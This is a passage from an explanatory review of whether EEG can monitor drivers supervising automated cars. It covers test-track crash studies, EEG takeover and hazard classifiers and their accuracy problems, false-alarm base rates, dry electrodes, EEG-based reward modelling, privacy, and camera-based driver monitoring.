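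A car could not use the whole 55 metres, because a computer has to record a brain response before classifying it. The P3b can last until about 700 ms, by which time the car has gone 23 metres. If the car then braked hard by itself, it would stop after 85 metres, 43 metres less than with the driver's own braking.

That figure assumes a classifier that is always right. The one Chavarriaga and colleagues used to detect wrong arrows was right about 68% of the time. A car that braked hard on such evidence would usually do so for no reason, with other traffic behind it. It could sound a warning instead, but the driver would still have to react, and most of the 43 metres would be lost.

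The larger problem is that a driver's brain responds to a hazard only if the driver notices it, so the car has no signal to detect when the driver misses the hazard. A measure of the driver's general state, such as alpha power, doesn't depend on a hazard, but it can only indicate that a takeover might go badly, not that one is necessary now.

### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised highly reliable automation. In two of these experiments, 76 drivers encountered an obstacle in their lane at the end of the drive, and the car did nothing to avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues later used videos of those drivers to time each step of their response.

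Participants followed another car for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg, at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and to act when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Participants also received reminders if they looked away too much. Then the car in front suddenly changed lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. Participants could also have seen the obstacle earlier, from the top of a rise 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again.

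Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so at least 20 of those who crashed were looking ahead when they did. The researchers counted any glance through the windscreen in the direction of travel as eyes on the road, so some drivers may not have been looking at the obstacle itself, but it was in their lane and the only other traffic was the leading car. None of the 21 who crashed braked, and the published percentages imply that seven of them never touched the wheel and ten never began to steer.

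| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Not required to | 12 of 46 |
| Obstacle was a car | 8 of 30 |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 13 of 46 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 21 of 46 |
| Medium trust | 0 of 4 |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 |

The groups differed far more in trust than in hand position. But drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link as an association.

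The timing of the responses is more informative for EEG research. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same moment, around 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. Those with low trust began to steer 1.91 seconds before it and those with high trust only 1.10 seconds, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Most of the delay therefore came after the driver had noticed something, and a P3 recorded at the moment of surprise might have looked much the same in both groups. Noticing may also have played some part, because among drivers with high trust, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although this difference was not significant at the study's corrected threshold (p = .028 against a limit of .01).

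A recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, reports similar results. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and were closer to a collision when they did. The time they took to look at the hazard differed significantly in only one type of event, and the study suggests that this difference may be a false positive.

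### Expecting the car to act

About 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite the instructions. Pipkorn and colleagues explain the drivers' late responses with predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) applied to driving in *Great expectations*. According to this theory, the brain continuously predicts its sensory input, and either acts or changes the prediction when the input doesn't match.

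As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows on the driver's retina, an effect called looming. A manual driver brakes or steers when the obstacle looms more than expected. A supervisor who believes that the car will brake expects a lot of looming first, because the car has always waited until a certain point to brake. The supervisor sees nothing unexpected until that point has passed, and by then little time is left. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a comparison with older technology that fits this explanation. When adaptive cruise control failed without warning to brake for a slowing car, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had never expected the system to brake for them.

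If this is right, it limits how much an error-related response could help. The N2 that follows a broken expectation should come when the car fails to brake at the expected moment, not when the obstacle appears, so the driver who trusts the car most would produce it latest. This prediction is untested because the test-track experiments did not use EEG.

Expectation cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still tracking the distance to the car in front, while the others were watching only in a general way and had to start judging looming from scratch. They also cite an analysis showing that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Looking at the road for the last ten seconds of a drive may therefore not make up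 for earlier inattention.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe such drivers as "out of the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a driver sees the road, acts on the controls and sees the result. Pipkorn and colleagues quote definitions by Merat and colleagues that depend on whether the person is physically controlling the car and whether they are monitoring the driving situation.

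| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| In physical control | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not in physical control | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A driver who supervises Level 2 automation well is on the loop, while one who steers while lost in thought is out of the loop, even in a car without automation. Merat and colleagues regard these as points on a continuum of engagement, not separate states.

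The definition does not specify what counts as monitoring. Nearly all the drivers who crashed were on the loop during the last seconds if judged by where they looked, but many were out of it if judged by what they did. A camera cannot resolve this, which is the best argument for measuring brain activity as well. But EEG has no agreed marker of monitoring either. High alpha suggests that a driver is taking in less of what they see, but a driver with normal alpha and a large P3 could process the obstacle fully and still wait for the car to brake, because they were monitoring the road but had misjudged what the car would do.

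A timely request largely removes the misjudgement. In their 2022 experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the test with a car that took full responsibility for driving and let people read or use a phone. The car asked them to take over 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the inflatable car, which was at least 6 seconds before the leading car moved aside. None of the 33 drivers crashed, even though they had not been watching the road at all. Of the 30 drivers who had met the same obstacle while supervising, without a warning, 8 crashed. Drivers who got the earlier request also braked earlier. The comparison between supervisors and non-supervisors is not randomised, because the groups took part in separate experiments, and all participants in the later one were Volvo employees.

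This is also a practical problem for predicting bad takeovers from EEG. The obvious use of such a prediction is to give a poorly prepared driver more time by issuing the takeover request earlier. But a car that detects the problem early enough to do this could give every driver more time without measuring brain activity. When the car can't detect the problem in advance, as in a silent failure, there is no takeover request to issue earlier.

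### Predicting a requested takeover from EEG

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, recruited 72 people aged 18 to 28 for a simulator experiment and obtained usable data from 69. The simulated Level 3 car drove at 100 km/h while participants typed Chinese characters on a tablet to the right of the wheel. The car signalled them to take over eight times in about an hour, each time roughly 10 seconds before a hazard, such as a landslide or a pedestrian, on a straight road or in a sharp bend. Three trained raters scored each takeover from video, and 199 were rated good, 206 medium and 108 poor.

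The researchers computed the strength of four frequency bands at 30 electrodes over the 20 seconds before each request. They then trained five kinds of classifier to predict the rating. The best, which combines many small decision trees, was right 84.2% of the time. A program that always answered "medium" would have been right 40% of the time. For poor takeovers, the ones a safety system would most need to catch, accuracy was only 68.9%.

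The headline accuracy of 84.2% is probably too high. Huang and Zhang cut each 20-second stretch into three-second windows that started one second apart, which gives 18 windows per takeover, all with the same rating. Neighbouring windows share two of their three seconds. If the program assigned windows to training and test sets at random, it could classify a test window correctly by matching it to training windows from the same takeover, a problem that could also affect Akash and colleagues' trust classifier. Huang and Zhang describe a five-fold split but do not mention keeping all the windows from each takeover, or each driver, in the same fold. They also chose the 20-second period and the final 130 measurements because these gave the best accuracy, and 84.2% comes from the best of 43 random splits, although the average was only slightly lower (83.5%).

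The most useful measurements may also partly reflect muscle activity. Twelve of the top 15 were in the beta band, which muscle activity can contaminate, and the top two came from T8, an electrode above the right ear and close to a jaw muscle. Huang and Zhang removed components that looked like muscle activity, but some may have remained. Drivers who had turned further towards the tablet, or were typing with more tension, could have had both a stronger beta signal at T8 and a worse takeover. The signal would still be useful for prediction, but a camera could record the same posture more cheaply. Huang and Zhang cite an earlier classifier that reached 84.3% with other physiological measurements and information about the surroundings, although it only had to separate good takeovers from bad ones.

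*Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over Control* (van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues, 2022) reports a null result from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Twenty-three people with an average age of 33 rode through a city in a simulated Level 3 car. They played an easy or a hard version of the computer game Snake, or no game. At intervals the car prompted them to take over because another car had stalled, either in their own lane, which required them to brake, or in the next lane, which did not.

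Distraction affected both brain activity and how quickly drivers braked. Average reaction time was 1.18 seconds without the game, 1.34 seconds with the easy version and 1.41 seconds with the hard one (partial eta squared of .048). Alpha, theta and beta power all differed between the conditions, most clearly over the 50 seconds before a request, when the effect sizes were .08, .05 and .09. But none of the three bands was related to reaction time in any of the six time windows the researchers tried, from 10 to 110 seconds before the request, and the largest effect size was .01.

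These results are compatible. If distraction were the only thing connecting alpha to braking, alpha would account for roughly .048 × .08, or 0.4%, of the variation in reaction time. A study of this size could not detect so weak a link. Judging from the printed statistics, there were about 240 braking responses, enough for a good chance of detecting a measure that explained at least 3% of the variation. The experiment is therefore consistent with a small relationship, but not with one strong enough to be useful for monitoring drivers.

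Two features of the design may have weakened the result. Each condition contained at least six requests, so drivers could hardly have been surprised by them. The order of the conditions was also fixed, so changes in EEG over the session could have been hard to separate from the effects of the game.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues measured only how fast people braked, while Huang and Zhang's raters judged the whole manoeuvre, so EEG might be better at predicting how well drivers control the car than how fast they respond. Until someone repeats the 84% result with drivers who were not in the classifier's training data, it is safer to rely on the null result. Research on takeover alerts does not settle the question. Lee and Yang (2020) recorded EEG around takeover alarms in a simulated Level 3 car, and van Miltenburg and colleagues cite their work as evidence that EEG can distinguish the difficulty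 of a side task. But the Dutch results show that detecting that a driver is busy is not the same as predicting how well they will take over.

### Older and cognitively impaired drivers

Attention often varies more among older drivers than among young ones, which should make a link with takeover performance easier to find. *Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults* (Tanaka, Hidaka and Mori, 2026) reviews 12 studies, only one of which involved takeovers. In that study, Devos and colleagues compared nine older people with normal cognition and five with cognitive impairment in a simulated Level 3 car that made emergency takeover requests. The cognitively impaired drivers reacted more slowly, and their frontal theta rose more during the takeover.

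Five people are too few to establish much, and the theta result is hard to reconcile with other experiments in the review, in which older drivers who steered worse had a *smaller* rise in theta when the task became harder. Tanaka and colleagues describe both patterns as disturbed regulation of theta. That may be correct, since a larger rise could reflect greater effort and a smaller one a failure to make that effort. But it leaves unclear which change a monitoring system should detect. Theta measured during the takeover also comes too late to predict it.

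The clearest evidence on P3b comes from manual driving. Karthaus and colleagues had 72 people in four age groups follow another car in a simulator while sights and sounds distracted them. Older drivers had a smaller P3b, and the oldest group, whose average age was 75, missed nearly 40% of the occasions when they should have braked. Age could have reduced the P3b and separately impaired braking, for example by slowing vision and movement.

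Alpha has similar support. In *EEG-Based Neurocognitive Metrics May Predict Simulated and On-Road Driving Performance in Older Drivers*, Rupp, Berka and colleagues (2019) tested 39 people with HIV and 63 healthy people, who also drove a 12-mile route on public roads. Alpha power was higher in the drivers rated unsafe on that route. In a night-driving experiment by Campagne and colleagues, described in *Age-Related Effect of Sleepiness on Driving Performance*, alpha rose with the number of times people ran off the road, but only among the youngest of three age groups. People in both studies were steering, and their alpha and errors developed together over a drive, whereas a takeover depends on what someone can do in the first seconds after not steering at all.

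### Whether the brain state causes the bad takeover

No study has shown that a lower P3 or higher alpha causes a worse takeover. Strictly, neither could be the cause, since both are signs of brain activity, but the state behind them, such as sleepiness or withdrawn attention, might be. In extreme cases it very probably is, because a sleeping driver cannot respond to a hazard. For awake supervisors, researchers have shown that automation, sleep loss and distraction can change the EEG, and that distraction can slow a takeover. They have not shown that drivers whose EEG changes more take over less well.

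Alpha is also unlikely to have a simple relationship with takeovers. It tends to fall when a side task makes people work harder and to rise when they become drowsy, and both states can delay a response. A driver absorbed in a phone and a driver half asleep could be equally slow, the first with below-average alpha and the second with above-average alpha. A study that included both might find no correlation between alpha and response time, even if alpha were informative about each state.

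To test the causal claim, researchers could randomly assign people to a normal or a short night's sleep, record EEG while they supervise an automated car, and end the drive with one unannounced failure. The causal claim would be much stronger if sleep loss raised alpha and delayed the response, and if the drivers with the largest rise in alpha within each group were also the slowest. Because each driver would face only one surprise, the study would need many drivers, about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3 between alpha and response time. A correlation of that size would still leave 91% of the variation in response time unexplained.

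## Reading a supervisor's brain signals in real time

Most EEG studies of supervision analyse the recordings after the drive and average over many events. A car that used EEG to protect its driver would have to interpret a second or two of one person's brain activity during the drive. In *Evaluation of a Dry EEG System for Application of Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Zander, Andreessen and colleagues (2017) call such a system a passive brain–computer interface, because it reads the wearer's state without a deliberate command. They suggest that a car could use it to adapt a takeover request, with a simple signal for an attentive driver and an earlier, more careful one for a sleeping driver.

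A decoder is a program that interprets the EEG. A recent decoder for traffic hazards was 85% accurate in people whose recordings it was trained on, but only 65% accurate in new people. Even at 85%, nearly all its alarms on an ordinary drive would be false.

### From the electrodes to an alarm

In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), participants wore a cap with 64 electrodes and conductive paste, and an amplifier sampled the voltage 1,000 times a second. The researchers kept frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz and replaced faulty channels with estimates from neighbouring electrodes. They then suppressed blinks and muscle activity with artifact subspace reconstruction, which compares each short stretch of EEG with a clean sample and rebuilds the parts that are abnormally large. They chose it over independent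 component analysis because it is fast enough to run live. Some other cleaning steps cannot run live. A zero-phase filter, for example, passes over the recording forwards and then backwards, so it needs data that has not been recorded yet.

The program then cuts the signal into windows. A longer window contains more evidence but delays the answer. *Decoding Neural Activity to Assess Individual Latent State in Ecologically Valid Contexts* (Gordon, McDaniel and colleagues, 2023) used three-second windows to estimate slow changes such as growing drowsiness. Windows of about two seconds worked slightly less well, and four or five seconds made no significant difference. A three-second delay hardly matters for detecting sleepiness, but it is much too long for a hazard. For hazards, Yang and colleagues used a 1.2-second window, from 0.2 seconds before the hazard began to 1 second after.

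Next, the decoder reduces each window to a few informative numbers, called features. In older systems, such as Chavarriaga and colleagues' wrong-arrow classifier, researchers chose the features by hand, for example alpha power or the voltage at certain moments. A neural network instead learns its features from examples. Yang and colleagues' network arranges 54 electrodes in a six-by-nine grid, so that electrodes next to each other on the head stay next to each other in the grid, and slides small filters across the grid and along time. It squares the filtered values, averages them over short intervals and takes the logarithm, which resembles calculating band power in decibels. Another component then tracks how these values change over the window before the network produces its output.

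During training, the network adjusts its 77,922 parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples. The error for one window is:

loss = −w × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and w is a weight that can be set higher for the rarer label. With a weight of 1, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The weights keep the network from scoring well by always choosing the more common label. They also mean that an output of 0.5 does not correspond to a 50% chance of danger on a real road.

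Researchers then test the decoder on windows left out of training. The choice of windows matters a lot, because EEG from the same person on the same day is similar. A random split lets the decoder benefit from this similarity. Leaving out all of a day's data shows whether the decoder still works when the electrodes and the person's mood have changed, and leaving out all of a person's data shows whether it would work for a new customer.

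Finally, someone has to set the threshold at which the output triggers an alarm. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real events that trigger an alarm, but reduces specificity, the share of uneventful windows that don't trigger one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random guessing would average 50%.

### Passengers watching hazards on a screen

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier version of the hazard decoder in *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles*. The 2024 and 2026 papers almost certainly use the same recordings, since both describe 15 volunteers aged 22 to 42, 12 of them men, with usable data from the same 11. The 2026 paper therefore adds tests but does not replicate the result in new people.

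Participants sat in a driving simulator on four days and watched 16 video clips of an automated drive. Each clip contained 25 events of 14 types, which gave about 400 events per person. For example, a pedestrian either stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement, a car in the next lane either cut in or did not, and a car ahead either braked hard or moved out of the lane. Participants pressed a key when they heard a certain sound or noticed danger, but they had no control over the car and no responsibility for it, so they were closer to passengers than to Level 2 supervisors.

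In 2024, the decoder detected 90.3% of dangerous windows and raised false alarms in 20.3% of the other windows, for a balanced accuracy of 85.0%. Tan and colleagues analysed ten of the 14 event types and did not report testing the decoder on people left out of training. Yang and colleagues used all 14 types, also reached 85.0%, and added harder tests.

| Test in the 2026 paper | Recordings used for training | Balanced accuracy |
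|---|---|---|
| Same person, all four days mixed | That person, same four days | 85.0% |
| Same person, new day | That person, three earlier days | 77.0% |
| Known person, shared decoder | Ten people, including that person | 77.4% |
| New person, shared decoder | Ten other people | 64.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to a car whose driver the decoder was not trained on. The standard deviation between people was 8.5 points, so the decoder was probably little better than guessing for some of them. One of the rival networks did slightly better on new people (66.1%). Training the decoder for each owner would help, but the new-day result required about three hours of recordings per person, with 300 staged events.

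Yang and colleagues also report 95.3% for what they call risk prediction, which uses EEG from 2 to 0.5 seconds before the event. The name is too strong, because the "risky" windows came before every encounter with another road user, including harmless ones, and the "safe" windows came from stretches with nobody nearby. The decoder therefore detects that something is ahead, which the car's own sensors would usually have detected already. In the 2024 paper, a simpler method did this with no false alarms in any of the 11 people. EEG rarely gives such clean results, so the two kinds of window may have differed in something easier to detect than a feeling of risk, such as eye movements towards an approaching car or the way the researchers cut and corrected the recordings.

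The same problem affects the 85% figure for detecting danger. The test set contained 736 dangerous windows, 388 windows with a harmless road user nearby and 1,320 with nobody nearby. Suppose a program ignored everything after the hazard began and simply called every encounter dangerous, using a risk predictor that was right 95.3% of the time for each kind of window:

- dangerous windows flagged: 95.3%
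- other windows correctly left alone: (0.953 × 1,320 + 0.047 × 388) ÷ 1,708 ≈ 74.7%
- balanced accuracy: (95.3 + 74.7) ÷ 2 = 85.0%

This program would match the published result without recognising danger at all. Testing whether the decoder can tell dangerous encounters from harmless ones would show what it adds, but neither paper reports such a test. The averaged recordings give some reason to think it could, since a car that cut in evoked a P3-like response over the back of the head after 200 to 300 ms, and a car that stayed in its lane did not. However, participants also pressed a key when they noticed danger, so a decoder could partly be detecting preparation for the key press.

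The network classifies a window in only 10.6 ms on a powerful graphics processor, but the window ends one second after the hazard begins, and cleaning the signal takes further time. The researchers also knew from the video exactly when each hazard began and placed the window accordingly. A car would not have this information and would have to classify a continuous series of windows, most of them badly aligned with any hazard. Neither team tested the decoder in this way.

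### Why almost every alarm would be false

The hazards in these videos came about once a minute, and 30% of the windows in the main test were dangerous. Real hazards are far rarer. Suppose that a decoder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and that one window in 1,000 contains a true event:

- correct alarms: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- false alarms: 999 × 0.20 = 199.8
- share of alarms that are correct: 0.8 ÷ 200.6 ≈ 0.4%

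Only one alarm in 250 would be correct. With one-second windows, the driver would get a false alarm every five seconds and would soon ignore the alarms or switch the system off. The higher sensitivity in the 2024 paper barely helps. With 90.3% sensitivity and a 20.3% false-alarm rate, only 0.44% of alarms would be correct.

If s is the sensitivity, r the share of windows with a true event and q the share of alarms that should be correct, then:

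required specificity = 1 − s × r × (1 − q) ÷ (q × (1 − r))

The table keeps sensitivity at 80%, with one event per 1,000 one-second windows.

| Share of alarms that are correct | Specificity needed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 80% | 719 |
| 10% | 99.28% | 26 |
| 50% | 99.92% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 99.991% | 0.3 |

Drivers would probably tolerate a loud warning only if at least half of its alarms were correct, and automatic braking would need a much higher share. These figures are generous because they assume one event per 1,000 seconds, which is more than three an hour. If the event came once in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving, specificity would have to reach 99.9992% for half of the alarms to be correct.

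A stricter threshold cannot close this gap unless the signal also improves. Suppose the decoder's scores for eventful and uneventful windows form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to allow 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Raising the threshold to reach 99.92% specificity would reduce sensitivity to about 7%, and only 8% of the alarms would be correct.

Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 0.8%, but sensitivity would fall to 51% and only about 6% of alarms would be correct. In practice errors cluster, because a loose electrode or a relaxed mood affects many consecutive windows. A sudden hazard also leaves no time to wait.

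Sleepiness is a more promising target because it is more common on some journeys and lasts longer, so the system could combine several minutes of evidence before reacting. If a driver is drowsy in one window out of ten on a night drive, a detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be correct in 31% of its alarms. The base rate of hazards would also be higher if the car used the EEG only when its own sensors gave ambiguous readings. If one in 20 of those moments were hazardous, about 17% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

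### Wearing electrodes in a car

Conductive gel gives a clean signal, but applying it takes time and the wearer has to wash it out. Dry electrodes press directly on the scalp instead. Zander and colleagues tested a cap with 16 of them on ten people, in a quiet room and in a parked Volkswagen with its engine and air conditioning running. After reading the manual, participants put on the cap in 105 seconds on average and then spent about five minutes adjusting the electrodes. They were not significantly slower than an experimenter, but their electrodes were on average 14 mm from where the experimenter had placed them, which is a problem for any decoder that relies on a signal from a particular spot.

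Zander and colleagues obtained EEG from eight of the ten participants. A classifier that recognised rare movements of a clock hand was wrong 12.6% of the time in the room and 14.5% in the car. Another, which used alpha activity to distinguish a relaxed person from a busy one, was wrong 28.3% of the time in the room and 35.1% in the car. Neither difference between room and car was significant, and they concluded that interference from the vehicle was unimportant.

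That conclusion is too favourable. The average response to the rare movements in the P3 range, measured over the top of the head, fell from 9.5 µV in the room to 5.2 µV in the car. If the error rate counts every movement equally, a program that labelled every movement ordinary would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

Movement is the larger obstacle. Head movements such as a shoulder check shifted the electrodes by 9.6 mm on average, arm movements by 7.6 mm and whole-body movements by 8.4 mm. The cap was unplugged while people moved, so these figures measure only where the electrodes ended up, not how much signal a moving driver would lose. A monitoring system also needs a rule for gaps in the signal. Treating a lost signal as inattention could warn drivers just as they check a blind spot, while ignoring the gap would leave them unmonitored during some of the most demanding moments of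 the drive.

Comfort fell from 7.5 out of 10 after an hour to 3 after two hours. Seven of the ten participants complained of dents or chafing, and four complained of headaches. Newer dry systems may be gentler, but two hours is an ordinary length for a motorway journey, and monitoring for sleepiness would be most useful on long journeys.

Electrodes around the ear avoid the hair and most of the pressure. Scanlon and colleagues' grid, which also had electrodes on the forehead, detected the rise in alpha during simulated supervision, although some of its frontal recordings were too noisy to use. Electrodes built into an earpiece would be the least conspicuous. But electrodes a few millimetres apart in one ear canal pick up nearly the same voltage, which leaves little difference to measure. They are also far from the midline of the head, where N2 and P3 are usually largest. Both designs are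 therefore more likely to detect the strong, lasting rhythms of sleepiness than the response to a single hazard. An earpiece may also muffle horns, sirens and the car's alerts.

### Differences between people

People's brains respond differently to the same hazard, and better electrodes would not change that. In Tan and colleagues' recordings, the P3-like response came 100 to 500 ms after a hazard began, depending on the person and the event. When the same car cut in, the response came at about 100 ms in one participant and 300 ms in another. A decoder tuned to the first participant could look for the response too early in the second. Responses also weakened during the experiment, probably because of fatigue or familiarity, so the signal may be weakest late in a long drive, when a supervisor most needs monitoring.

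One way to handle these differences is to learn patterns that many people share. Gordon and colleagues trained one network to distinguish alert from drowsy driving, using data from 14 people, and another to distinguish one task from two simultaneous tasks, using data from 17. They scaled each person's signal by its typical variation. They also trained on two copies of the data, one with eye movements and one without, so that the networks would not rely on eye movements alone.

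They then applied the networks, without retraining, to 18 other people driving a simulator on a moving platform, with speed and lane control available in some drives. As these people's EEG grew more like the patterns from the original experiments, their behaviour changed in the same direction as in those experiments. This is encouraging evidence that some brain patterns carry over to new people and more realistic tasks. But a pattern that tracks behaviour across a group can still be too unreliable to justify an alarm for one driver.

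### Using brain responses to train the car

Carmakers could avoid both the false alarms and the uncomfortable caps by using EEG only during development. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, accepted at the computer vision conference CVPR. They used human brain responses to teach a simulated car when to brake.

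The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest because of motion sickness or poor engagement with the task. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In the emergency braking scenario, they followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds, with another car close behind them. Their brains produced a larger P3 response when they had to brake themselves than when a computer controlled the pedals and they only steered. Later peaks in this response were associated with later braking (p = .044), but the paper does not specify whether it tested this link across people or across trials.

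The researchers labelled each braking event "high" if the brain response exceeded 1.7 µV from trough to peak and "low" otherwise, a threshold they chose to divide the events in half. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from simplified images of the road. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the team assigned the data to training and test sets at random, so the 82% does not measure how well the network predicts the responses of new people.

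The prediction then became part of the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the simulated car received:

reward = −p + following-distance term + collision term + standstill term

Here p is the predicted probability of a strong brain response. The car therefore lost up to one point per step in situations likely to evoke such a response. Zhuang and colleagues interpret these as situations that people find demanding. The car lost 100 points for a collision. The following-distance term rewarded a gap of one to two seconds to the car ahead, and the standstill term discouraged the car from avoiding trouble by stopping.

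The program weights each future step at 95% of the one before, so a penalty of one point at every step, continued forever, adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 points. The brain signal could steer the car away from difficult situations without ever outweighing the penalty for a collision.

Zhuang and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it in a simulated town it had not trained in. The driving score combines distance completed with a penalty for collisions and has a maximum of 100.

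| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from recorded human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward from people's comparisons of video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward from predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based reward had the highest average in both scenarios, but if the printed ranges are standard deviations over five runs, only some of the differences are convincing. In emergency braking, its 63-point gain over standard reinforcement learning is almost four times the standard error of 16. Its 13-point gain over video comparisons is smaller than the standard error of 22 and could easily be chance. In the left-turn scenario, its 12-point gain over standard reinforcement learning is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 10.

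It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed. The network predicts the response from road images alone, so it can learn only what is visible in them, such as how quickly the car ahead is getting closer. A hand-written penalty for closing in too fast might have helped just as much. Training the network on shuffled brain labels, or replacing its output with a simple measure of distance, would test this, but the published comparisons include neither.

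The method cannot detect whether a driver is watching the road. Nobody wears electrodes in the finished car, and the predicted response would be the same whether the driver was alert or asleep. The method may help supervisors indirectly, since they should have fewer errors to catch if the car avoids more of the situations that people find demanding.

### Privacy

Training a car with EEG from paid volunteers also raises fewer privacy concerns than recording customers every day. Yang and colleagues warn that EEG may contain sensitive information about what people think and feel. They call for informed consent, secure handling, controlled access and openness about how the data are used.

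A recording made to detect drowsiness can later serve other purposes. Gordon and colleagues cite work that uses related methods to recognise emotions and diagnose neurological conditions. These methods may be unreliable when applied to one person, especially with a few dry electrodes, but even a wrong inference about someone's health can harm them. Consent offers little protection if an employer requires the headset in a company vehicle. After a crash, an insurer or a court might want the recording and could overinterpret a rise in alpha power.

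The safest design would process the signal inside the car, keep only the resulting alert and delete the EEG within seconds. Yang and colleagues' network is small enough to make this plausible. But engineers would then have no recordings to use for investigating false alarms or adapting the decoder to the driver, and that adaptation raised its accuracy from 65% to between 77% and 85%.

### Whether EEG would add anything to a camera

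Cameras can track a driver's eyes and head without contact, so to be worth using, EEG has to detect something they miss. The best candidate is a driver who looks at the road without taking it in. Baldwin and colleagues' results suggest that EEG can detect a wandering mind. It can also detect attention to something outside the centre of gaze, which eye tracking cannot, as Zhuang and colleagues point out.

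EEG might not have helped the drivers who hit the obstacle on Pipkorn and colleagues' test track with their eyes on the road. Most of them had expected the car to act, so they could have waited even after a normal brain response. EEG also may not warn of sleepiness any earlier than eyelid closure does, because most measures from Scanlon and colleagues' wearable EEG grid changed no earlier.

Combining the two signals is difficult because it either adds false alarms or misses more inattention. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera system has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for inattention, the EEG has 80% for both, and their errors are independent. If either signal can trigger an alarm, specificity drops to 79% because the driver also gets the EEG's false alarms. If both must agree, specificity rises to 99.8% but sensitivity falls to 72%. Requiring agreement also prevents an alarm when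 the driver's face looks attentive and only the EEG indicates inattention, which is the case that justifies using EEG.

For ordinary drivers today, the case against using EEG is stronger than the case for it. Accuracy is low for new people, no hazard decoder has been shown to work live on a real road, and drivers won't wear a cap that hurts after two hours. The case for EEG is better in research and perhaps in professional night driving, where sleepiness is common and an employer could provide equipment and calibration, provided that drivers can refuse it without penalty.

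To show that EEG adds something to camera monitoring, researchers would have to record both in the same supervisors, include unannounced failures, and test the system on people left out of training. They could then compare a camera-only system with a combined one at the same rate of false alarms and count how many more inattentive supervisors the combined system detected. Yang and colleagues propose adding eye tracking to their decoder but have not yet tested the combination.

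EEG could also improve driver-monitoring cameras without drivers having to wear electrodes. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network to predict brain responses from pictures of the road. Researchers could similarly train one on video of drivers' faces, using EEG from volunteers to label moments of lost attention. The network could detect only lapses that show in the eyes or face, but it might pick up signs too subtle for a human rater to label.

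## Attention prompts, driver monitoring and the rules on them

Few drivers will wear electrodes, so production cars estimate attention from the hands, head and eyes. The rules for partial automation rely on the same signals. These signals can show that a driver is looking at a phone or has fallen asleep, but not that a driver watching the road is thinking about something else.

### What a car can measure

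The simplest method of driver monitoring uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the slight twisting force of hands resting on the wheel. On a straight road, a relaxed grip may exert too little torque to register, and a weight hung on the rim can imitate a hand. Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive rim, which can detect a relaxed grip.

Other systems point a camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates which way the head is facing, where the eyes are looking and how far the eyelids are open. Long blinks suggest sleepiness, as do eyelids that are mostly closed for a growing share of each minute.

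| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque or touch | Hands off the wheel | A driver holding the wheel while reading a phone |
| Head position | A head turned away from the road | A glance made with the eyes alone |
| Gaze | Eyes off the road | Thoughts elsewhere while the eyes face forward |
| Eyelid closure | Sleepiness and sleep | Boredom or mind wandering with the eyes open |

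Mind wandering is hard to detect with any of these signals. It did not make the participants in Baldwin and colleagues' study steer erratically, and a camera might pick up only subtle changes. Cameras detect sleepiness better because it affects the eyelids. No signal in the table would reliably detect the problem in drivers like those on Pipkorn and colleagues' test track, who looked ahead and still hit an obstacle.

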